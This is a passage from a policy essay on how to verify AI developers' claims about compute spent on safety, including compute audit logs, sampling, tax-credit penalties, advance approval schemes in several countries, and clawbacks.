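The second reading fits OpenAI's wording best. The true figures could be higher, since "secured" may include chips that OpenAI had ordered by July 2023 but not yet received.

Even on that reading, OpenAI could have given safety nothing for three years and still kept its promise in the fourth. A fifth of 103,000 chips for four years is the same amount of computing as 82,400 chips for one year, which is less than 5% of the company's 2025 capacity. The four years end in July 2027, so nobody can yet show that OpenAI has broken the literal promise. The people on the team still had reason to feel misled, since they needed the chips in 2023 and 2024.

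The New Yorker's figure is also inconclusive. If the team got 1% to 2% of OpenAI's 2024 compute, it had between 3,900 and 7,700 chips, and the upper end would satisfy the 5% reading. If the share refers to 2023 compute, the team had about 1,000 to 2,100 chips and fell short of every reading but the last. Older chips complicate the calculation further because they do less work per hour than an H100.

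### What developers report now

Anthropic more recently estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research and development compute excludes the compute that serves customers. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If research still had that share in July, safety work used about 3.6% of the company's total compute.

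The 6% estimate covers a single week, and Anthropic decided which jobs counted as safety. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. An outside check on the 6% would be more useful than another year of company estimates.

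The 20% of extra compute that OpenAI says it uses to monitor its AI agents is separate from its pledge. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the figure dates from August 2026, when the company paused some of its frontier training. If OpenAI monitored everything it ran, monitoring would use a sixth of its total compute, including the monitoring itself. Under Altman's 2024 wording, the company could count that towards the pledge, although monitoring today's agents is quite different from research on controlling a superintelligence.

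Outsiders have also tried counting people. In a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimates that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. Counting job titles will miss a safety specialist in a product team and include a "safety" manager who mostly handles complaints.

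None of these figures shows where the safety compute came from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. If the lab takes chips for safety from its customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. If it takes them from capability research, new capabilities arrive later and safety researchers get more time. A developer that raised its safety share from 4% to 10% could have done either. Gan also finds that a lab loses little by committing to a fixed safety share before it knows how well safety research will work, unless that research also advances capabilities.

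*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a November 2026 post by the LessWrong user ptd, proposes that developers commit to using 25% of their compute for safety once models score 205 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where GPT-6 Astra scores 169. An outside group publishes the index, so everyone could see when the commitment fell due, but they would still need to know which compute the 25% was a share of and which work counted as safety.

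### Records an auditor could use

The most detailed plan for checking such figures comes from people who want to slow AI development. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers publish a breakdown of their compute every two weeks and that an independent auditor verify it. Larsen and Dean (2026) introduce the plan on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and say that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

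Their definition is probably stricter than a tax credit's would be. They count any compute that makes models more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer, and they concede that the boundary has many edge cases. By that rule, most training on human feedback is capabilities work, but a developer could claim the same training as alignment under the eight categories in the tax credit memo. An auditor who verified a developer's published breakdown would therefore not have verified its tax claim.

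Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, a developer would log every job with its chip-hours, the type of chip, the time it ran and, for research jobs, the owner, code and datasets. The log would also link each research job to any AI agent that launched it and any further jobs it launched, and each monitoring job to the work it monitored. It would have no field for the job's purpose. The developer would classify jobs afterwards, using AI and human reviewers, and the auditor could compare each label with the job's code and data.

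Developers already hold some of these records. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. To calculate that median, it must have metered each person's use. With a staff list, an auditor could match the owner of each "safety" job to a team and a manager, and ask why, for example, someone in the coding product group had launched one.

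The auditor also needs to know how many chips the developer has, because an accurate log can still leave out half the chips. Contracts, invoices and the cloud companies' records would supply that total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group estimates the compute that five leading developers use for research and for serving customers, including chips they rent. Such estimates could serve as a rough cross-check and reveal a total that is far too low, but they don't split research into safety and capabilities.

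Dean and Larsen want idle chips counted separately and want developers to publish the ratios they use to convert between chip types. Both rules matter for a small category like safety. If an old chip does a third of an H100's work, a company that gave its safety team 6,000 old chips and counted them as 6,000 H100s would overstate the team's compute by a factor of three.

### Drawing a sample

Nobody can read the code behind every job, so Dean and Larsen suggest that each disclosure describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. A project that used ten times as much compute as another would be ten times as likely to be chosen.

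An auditor who samples 30 projects will usually detect large abuses but often miss small ones. The table's figures apply only if the auditor recognises every mislabeled project in the sample.

| Share of the claimed compute that is mislabeled | Chance that a sample of 30 contains none of it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 5% | 21% |

An auditor checking a subsidy claim could afford a bigger sample. A 5% error in an $80 million claim is $4 million of spending and $1 million of credit, enough to pay for many days of an expert's time.

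### Size is easier to verify than purpose

A log backed by chip records can show that a job ran, on which chips and for how long. An auditor with the code and data could rerun part of it. None of this proves why the company ran the job, and when a technique is useful for both safety and products, the code for a safety experiment may be identical to the code for a product improvement.

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method would withstand a company determined to cheat. They worry most about computing that isn't logged and capabilities work under another label, and warn that both can happen without anyone explicitly lying. For example, a team whose project the classifier has rejected will naturally describe the next one a little differently.

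Unlogged computing distorts a safety percentage more than a subsidy claim. Suppose a developer uses 4 of its 100 chips for safety, then moves 50 chips' worth of capabilities work to a contractor whose chips aren't in the log. Its reported safety share doubles to 8%, though it does no more safety work. A credit paid per dollar of safety spending would not increase. Relabeling capabilities work as safety work would raise both the percentage and the credit.

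With additional measures, Dean and Larsen think auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even against strong efforts to mislead them. That would be accurate enough for their purpose, because they want capabilities research to fall from about two thirds of a developer's compute to a fifth, and a 6% error could not hide a failure to make a change that large. But it would be far too inaccurate for checking a safety claim. In their example of a developer today, research without capabilities benefits takes only 4% of compute. If the 6% refers to all compute, an audit of the hypothetical developer with the $1 billion cluster could be off by $60 million on a traced safety claim of $80 million.

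A tax authority could get more precise results because it doesn't need to classify every job on the cluster. It can require the developer to prove that each job it claims qualifies, as American courts do with research credits, and reject claims with weak records.

### Trade secrets

Developers will object, with some justification, that logs of this kind reveal their research plans. A competitor who saw which experiments used the most chips would learn what a company thinks will work.

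METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how one compromise worked. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and developers, had a high level of access to Anthropic, and Anthropic could redact non-public information from the published report. METR could publish its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

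Readers of that report have to trust METR's judgement, but they at least know where they are doing so. METR had access to the redacted evidence and still had doubts. It says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers shared its uncertainty.

Secrecy is less of an obstacle to checking a tax claim than to checking a public pledge. American tax returns are confidential, so a developer could show examiners its job logs without showing its competitors. The IRS would need examiners who could understand the logs, which HMRC lacked in the Get Onbord case. If the IRS hired outside specialists, many of the best qualified would have worked for the developer they were checking or one of its few rivals.

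### What state laws require

Three American states have passed laws on the safety of the most advanced AI models, but none of these laws appears to require developers to report what they spend on safety.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours, from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large developers, the first such rule in any state, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

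These laws could still cover spending indirectly, because each developer writes its own framework and could include a spending figure. Dean and Larsen want developers to publish their compute breakdown through a channel that punishes misreporting. They recommend starting with the SB 53 framework, then moving to a channel with heavier liability, such as financial disclosures. If a developer with a 20% commitment in its framework operated in Illinois, its auditor would have good reason to ask what the 20% was a share of and how much of it the company had delivered.

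Few companies will volunteer for that. California also lets a developer revise its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change, so a company could drop a spending commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

The whistleblower protections in SB 53 may help more, since most of what the public knows about the 20% pledge came from insiders. Kahn's sources feared for their jobs or their shares. OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its exit documents. California now protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. That would usually not cover an engineer who reported that a safety tax claim included a product team's training job.

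## Advance approval, clawbacks and penalties

An auditor or an insider may expose a false claim after the firm has received the money. Whether that discourages other firms depends on how often it happens and how much the exposed firm loses.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a firm gains a credit C by relabeling ordinary spending. With probability p, the tax authority discovers this, takes back the credit and adds a penalty of f times the credit. The firm's average gain is

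C − p(1 + f)C

The false claim is therefore profitable unless p(1 + f) is at least 1. The table applies this rule to the standard American penalties and the maximum British penalties under the Finance Act 2007.

| Type of error | Penalty, as a share of the tax at stake | Chance of discovery needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable mistake, either country | 0% | 100% |
| Negligence or a large understatement, US | 20% | 83% |
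| Careless, UK | Up to 30% | 77% |
| Deliberate, UK | Up to 70% | 59% |
| Civil fraud, US | 75% | 57% |
| Deliberate and concealed, UK | Up to 100% | 50% |

HMRC checked 17% of research claims in 2023–24. If a wrong claim had the same chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be about 4.9 times the credit, on top of repaying it, to cancel the expected gain from claiming.

The real chance of catching a wrong claim was higher because HMRC chooses claims that look risky. HMRC says 77% of its checks that year led to a correction, while its random audits of 2021–22 claims found that around half of those from small and medium-sized companies were at least partly wrong. That implies the 9,700 checks caught about 7,500 of some 30,000 wrong claims, or 25%. The estimate is rough because many checks concern earlier years' claims. At 25%, the penalty would have to be three times the credit. If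 only a third of claims were wrong, as HMRC's later random audits found for 2023–24, the chance was about 37%, and the penalty would still have to be about 1.7 times the credit.

The chance of discovery also tends to rise with the amount relabeled. If each extra relabeled dollar raises it by a, and the credit rate is s, a firm that relabels M dollars gains sM − sa(1 + f)M² on average, which is largest at M = 1/(2a(1 + f)). If the chance rises by one percentage point per $1 million, the firm does best by relabeling about $42 million under a 20% penalty and $25 million under a 100% penalty. The credit rate doesn't affect the best amount, because a higher rate raises the credit and the expected repayment and penalty in the same proportion. In the model from the first section, by contrast, doubling the credit rate doubled relabeling because the cost parameter k stayed fixed.

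A firm may also lose customers, staff or investors, and its managers may face criminal charges. If the chance of discovery is 17% and the penalty is 20%, a further loss of 4.7 times the credit would deter the claim. For a $10 million credit, that is $47 million, or about 0.005% of investors' $965 billion valuation of Anthropic in May. Slight damage to its reputation would be enough, but only if the public learned of the false claim.

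A firm can avoid the penalty by showing that it acted reasonably, as the chicken producer George's did by arguing that it had relied on its adviser. An AI developer that booked a product team's training job as alignment research could call the dispute an honest disagreement over a definition and repay only the credit and interest. Without a penalty, such claims are profitable on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 100%.

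### Approving projects in advance

Some countries decide what counts as research before they pay. Norway, the Netherlands and Germany require a decision from a specialist body, while Canada and the UK make this optional.

| Scheme | Who judges the research | When | Who checks the spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, SkatteFUNN | Research Council | By year-end, if the firm applies before 1 September | The firm's auditor and the tax authority |
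| Netherlands, WBSO | Netherlands Enterprise Agency (RVO) | Before the work, with up to four applications a year | RVO and the tax authority |
| Germany, research allowance | Certification body (BSFZ) | Before, during or after the work | Tax office |
| Canada, pre-claim approval (optional) | Canada Revenue Agency | Within 8 weeks | Canada Revenue Agency |
| UK, targeted advance assurance (optional) | HMRC | Target of 40 days | HMRC |

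SkatteFUNN cuts a firm's tax by 19% of its project costs, on up to 25 million kroner of costs a year, according to the Norwegian government's consultation paper *Høringsnotat* (2026). The Research Council received 2,644 applications in 2024 and accepted 79% of them as research, according to its *Porteføljeanalyse 2025* (2025).

In Germany, the BSFZ certifies projects free of charge, and the tax office bases its decision on the certificate. It then pays 25% of qualifying costs, or 35% for small and medium-sized firms. Because firms can apply after finishing a project, the certificate doesn't stop them from searching past work for projects to relabel as research.

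Canada has offered pre-claim approval since April 1, 2026 (Canada Revenue Agency, *Innovate with confidence*, 2026). It is open to businesses with gross income below $25 million (Canada Revenue Agency, *How to apply for pre-claim approval*, 2026). A technical adviser from the agency meets with the firm for two to five hours to ask what is already known, what is uncertain and which experiments the firm plans. The meeting is compulsory for new claimants (Canada Revenue Agency, *After you apply*). The agency reviews approved firms' spending in 90 days instead of 180, according to a government statement quoted by BIOTECanada (2026).

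The UK already had an assurance service for small companies claiming for the first time, but few used it. BDO's *R&D tax relief advance clearances* reports around 80 applications in 2023–24, when HMRC received 61,000 claims. HMRC's *Research and development tax relief advance clearances* (2025), which summarizes 110 consultation responses, reports that companies and advisers complained of slow and inconsistent answers, and that some saw the service as an early chance for HMRC to reject a claim.

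An HMRC pilot that began on May 18, 2026 lets any small or medium-sized company ask for advance assurance on up to two difficult areas, such as whether a project is research. The company supplies an overview, a spending forecast and the name of a competent professional. According to HMRC's *Apply for targeted advance assurance on up to 2 areas*, a company can't appeal a refusal but can still claim the relief. Canada also bars appeals and lets a company claim after a refusal.

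### Real approval, false costs

Approval establishes that a project, as described, would be research, but it can't establish that the firm will carry it out or what it will cost. In the early years of SkatteFUNN, officials gave more weight to a project's research content than to whether its budget was realistic, according to Norway's statistics office (SSB 2007).

Norway's tax authority checked 200 firms in 2018 and found that more than half had over-reported the hours spent on their projects. The firms' auditors had not noticed, according to Revisjon og Regnskap (2021), an auditors' journal. In another case, an audit firm had signed off on two projects costing just under 40 million kroner, and more than 80% of that cost did not belong to the projects.

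Between 2021 and 2025 the authority checked about 1,150 projects and reduced the claims for about 300, cutting support by 290 million kroner. It picks projects by risk, so these figures don't measure how common wrong claims are. In several cases the firm had never intended to do the project and claimed its ordinary running costs instead. Some advisers wrote the application, prepared the timesheets and chose which costs to claim. Some applicants sent in different versions of an application until the Research Council approved one.

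By March 31 each year, Dutch firms must report the hours and costs they actually incurred in the previous year (RVO's *WBSO Statement*). The agency, RVO, can then make corrections and impose fines (RVO, 2025). *Evaluatie Wet Bevordering Speur- en Ontwikkelingswerk (WBSO) 2018* (Brouwer, de Jong and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation for the economics ministry, reports that RVO carried out 5,178 audits from 2018 to 2022. RVO corrected the figures in 25% of its audits of hours and wages and 40% of its audits of other costs.

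Advance approval probably stops some claims for work that isn't research. Norway rejects 21% of applications at the start, while in the UK, where companies claimed without approval, 30% of small and medium-sized companies' claims in 2021–22 involved no qualifying research. But Norway may have rejected some real research projects that firms described badly, and some firms with weak projects may never apply. These figures don't show how much approval reduces the total amount wrongly claimed.

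Auditors have trouble filling the gap. Norwegian guidance expects them to confirm that a firm has a suitable system for recording time, but not that staff worked the hours. An auditor who refuses to sign will probably lose the client's whole account, which is worth far more than the fee for one certificate. *Revisjon og Regnskap* suggests that auditors subtract the claimed project costs from several years of accounts and look at what remains. If the ordinary business seems to run on almost no staff, the firm has probably recorded hours of ordinary work as project hours.

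### Getting the money back

A clawback recovers a subsidy from a claimant that did not meet its conditions. HMRC generally has 12 months from the date of a claim to open a check. After that, it can still reassess the tax if its officers could not reasonably have spotted the error from the information they had, and it has longer to do so if the company behaved worse. The IRS usually has three years from the filing of a return, with no limit for fraud. Under these rules, a company that describes its projects fully and accurately gains some certainty once the first period ends.

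Recovery also fails when a firm can no longer repay. About 80% of SkatteFUNN support is paid in cash, because the recipients owe less tax than the deduction is worth. If the state can collect only a share c of what it is owed, the condition for deterrence becomes p × c × (1 + f) ≥ 1. With a 50% chance of discovery and a 100% penalty, a false claim breaks even on average when the state collects everything. If the state collects half, the firm keeps half of the credit on average.

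The remedy is to check claims before paying them, and HMRC tries to do this where it can. But this makes honest companies wait longer for their money, which matters most to start-ups. A government could instead pay four-fifths of a credit at once and hold back the rest until the time limit for checks expires.

### Making advisers pay

An adviser on commission can profit from a false claim even when the client has to repay it. In the United States, a person who prepares a return with an unreasonable claim can owe $1,000 or half the fee, whichever is greater. For wilful or reckless conduct, the penalty is $5,000 or three quarters of the fee, whichever is greater. On a $100,000 fee, the adviser keeps $50,000 after the first penalty or $25,000 after the second, unless the client recovers the fee. Such penalties would not deter by themselves even if the IRS discovered every false claim. Taking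 back the whole fee plus a share of the false credit would deter more.

Losing a licence is a heavier penalty than any of these fines. In 2024 Norway's financial regulator revoked an auditor's licence over four SkatteFUNN certificates after concluding that the auditor knew the conditions were not met. It reversed the decision when the auditor appealed with new information, according to Finanstilsynet's *Tilsynsrapport* (2024). Regulators can use this penalty only against advisers who need a licence. Some respondents to the British consultation wanted compulsory accreditation for research advisers and a register of those with a record of bad claims.

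A large AI developer would probably prepare its claim in-house, so rules for outside advisers would matter less. A safety credit could instead require the lead researcher on each project to sign a statement of its purpose. A researcher who cares about safety may refuse to sign one that calls a product team's training job safety research, and a tax manager would then have to find someone else to sign.

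### Approving AI safety work

Tax officials could not judge an alignment project on their own. HMRC now has a panel of six independent experts in fields that include AI, but it advises on guidance and doesn't assess individual claims. Norway's arrangement is a better model because a research body with access to specialists classifies the work and the tax authority checks what it cost. The number of applications should be manageable. If ten developers submitted 100 projects each, the total of 1,000 would be well under half the number Norway's Research Council handled in 2024.

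The eight-week wait is a harder problem for a team that changes its experiments every few days. British respondents said that advance approval suits small companies badly because their projects keep evolving. Among Dutch users, 65% thought the WBSO fitted the way firms run open and digital research projects. The rest complained mainly that it works poorly for iterative software development.

Officials could approve a programme of work for six months instead of approving each experiment. For example, they might approve research into whether a model hides its intentions from monitoring tools, and the developer could then run any job that served that aim. A programme called "making agents more reliable" would be too broad, since it would cover most product work. Officials would need to write down what each programme excludes, such as jobs that product teams request.

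Those exclusions would also make it easier to charge much higher penalties. A developer that booked a product team's job under a programme that expressly excluded such jobs could hardly call it an honest disagreement, so officials could treat it as a deliberate error.

Advance approval is most useful for preventing firms from relabeling spending after the fact. More than 80% of SkatteFUNN projects list January 1 as their start date, but firms submit about 70% of applications close to the September deadline. Because they can claim costs for the whole year, much of the spending happens before anyone has assessed the project. Norway's government proposes that from January 2027 firms should claim only costs incurred after approval. Under that rule, an AI developer that finished a $40 million training run in March could not decide in December to claim it as safety research.

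### Penalties and recapture for a safety credit

With only a handful of large claimants, officials could audit every claim every year. The chance of discovery would then depend mostly on whether the auditor recognises a mislabeled job. If experts recognised one in three mislabeled jobs, the penalty would have to be 200% of the credit to deter mislabeling.

Officials would not have to examine every job. Suppose they draw a random sample of jobs, weighted by cost, from an $80 million claim and find that 20% of the sample doesn't qualify. If the law let them cut the whole claim by 20%, they would reduce the credit by $4 million, including money for jobs that nobody had examined. On average, this would recover the credit on all the ineligible spending that auditors can recognise. The law would have to authorise this explicitly. In the Phoenix Design case, the court's ruling on three sample projects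 did not bind the parties on the other 235.

Officials must also decide what triggers a clawback. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would recapture tax benefits from unsafe developers, but a serious accident is little evidence of whether an earlier claim was honest. To deter relabeling, the trigger should be a fact about the claim that an auditor can verify, such as that the developer deleted the job logs, failed to publish the promised findings, or ran the job for a product team.

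A harsher rule would take back the whole credit when any part of the claim was false, much as Chinese firms lose their tax benefits after serious fraud. A developer that relabeled 5% of its claim would risk losing 20 times what it had gained, so even a 5% chance of discovery would deter it. The rule would be unfair where experts disagree about what counts as safety work, so it should apply only when a developer falsifies its records. In an ordinary dispute, the developer should lose only the disputed part of the credit.

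### Whether strict checks leave only the largest developers

Each of these defences adds paperwork, which large companies can handle more easily. Tekna (2026), a Norwegian union for science and technology graduates, objects that the proposed SkatteFUNN rules could delay projects and raise firms' internal costs. It supports letting the Research Council and the tax authority share more information, which would help officials without adding paperwork. The Council already gives the tax authority the names of applicants it suspects, and a large share of the resulting checks have found abuse or broken rules.

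Small firms still use the existing schemes despite compulsory approval. In 2025 the WBSO had 18,932 users, 97% of them small or medium-sized, according to RVO's *Jaarverslag WBSO in 2025* (2026). Most users spend less than 100 hours a year on it, and Brouwer and colleagues estimate that those who hire an adviser pay 7% to 8% of the average benefit. The agency's running costs were 1.4% of the scheme's budget. In Norway, firms with 20 or fewer employees accounted for 58% of the projects approved in 2024.

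Among Dutch firms with at least ten workers that did their own research, the share using the WBSO fell from 73% in 2013 to 64% in 2021. Some firms told the evaluators that refusals had discouraged them or that the paperwork wasn't worth it, and Brouwer and colleagues think this mainly affected firms with small projects. The fall may also have other causes, such as a growing gap between what firms call research and what the scheme accepts.

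The loss depends on the size of the fixed cost. If claiming a 25% safety credit costs a firm $30,000 a year, the firm gains if it spends more than $120,000 on safety. If requirements for job logs, outside experts and an annual audit raise that cost to $300,000, it must spend more than $1.2 million to gain. A start-up with five safety researchers who cost $400,000 each would still gain $200,000, but one with two would lose $100,000.

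A government could therefore ask small claimants only for advance approval and payroll records, and require job logs and yearly audits above a limit such as $5 million of claimed spending. The limit would have to apply to a whole corporate group. SkatteFUNN's cap applies to each company separately, and the Norwegian government wants one cap per group, partly to stop groups from exploiting the separate caps.

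Lighter rules for small claims are also risky, since the smallest British claims had the highest error rates. Random audits of a few small claims each year would show whether errors were similarly common under the lighter rules, and the state could pay the audit costs of any firm whose claim proved correct.
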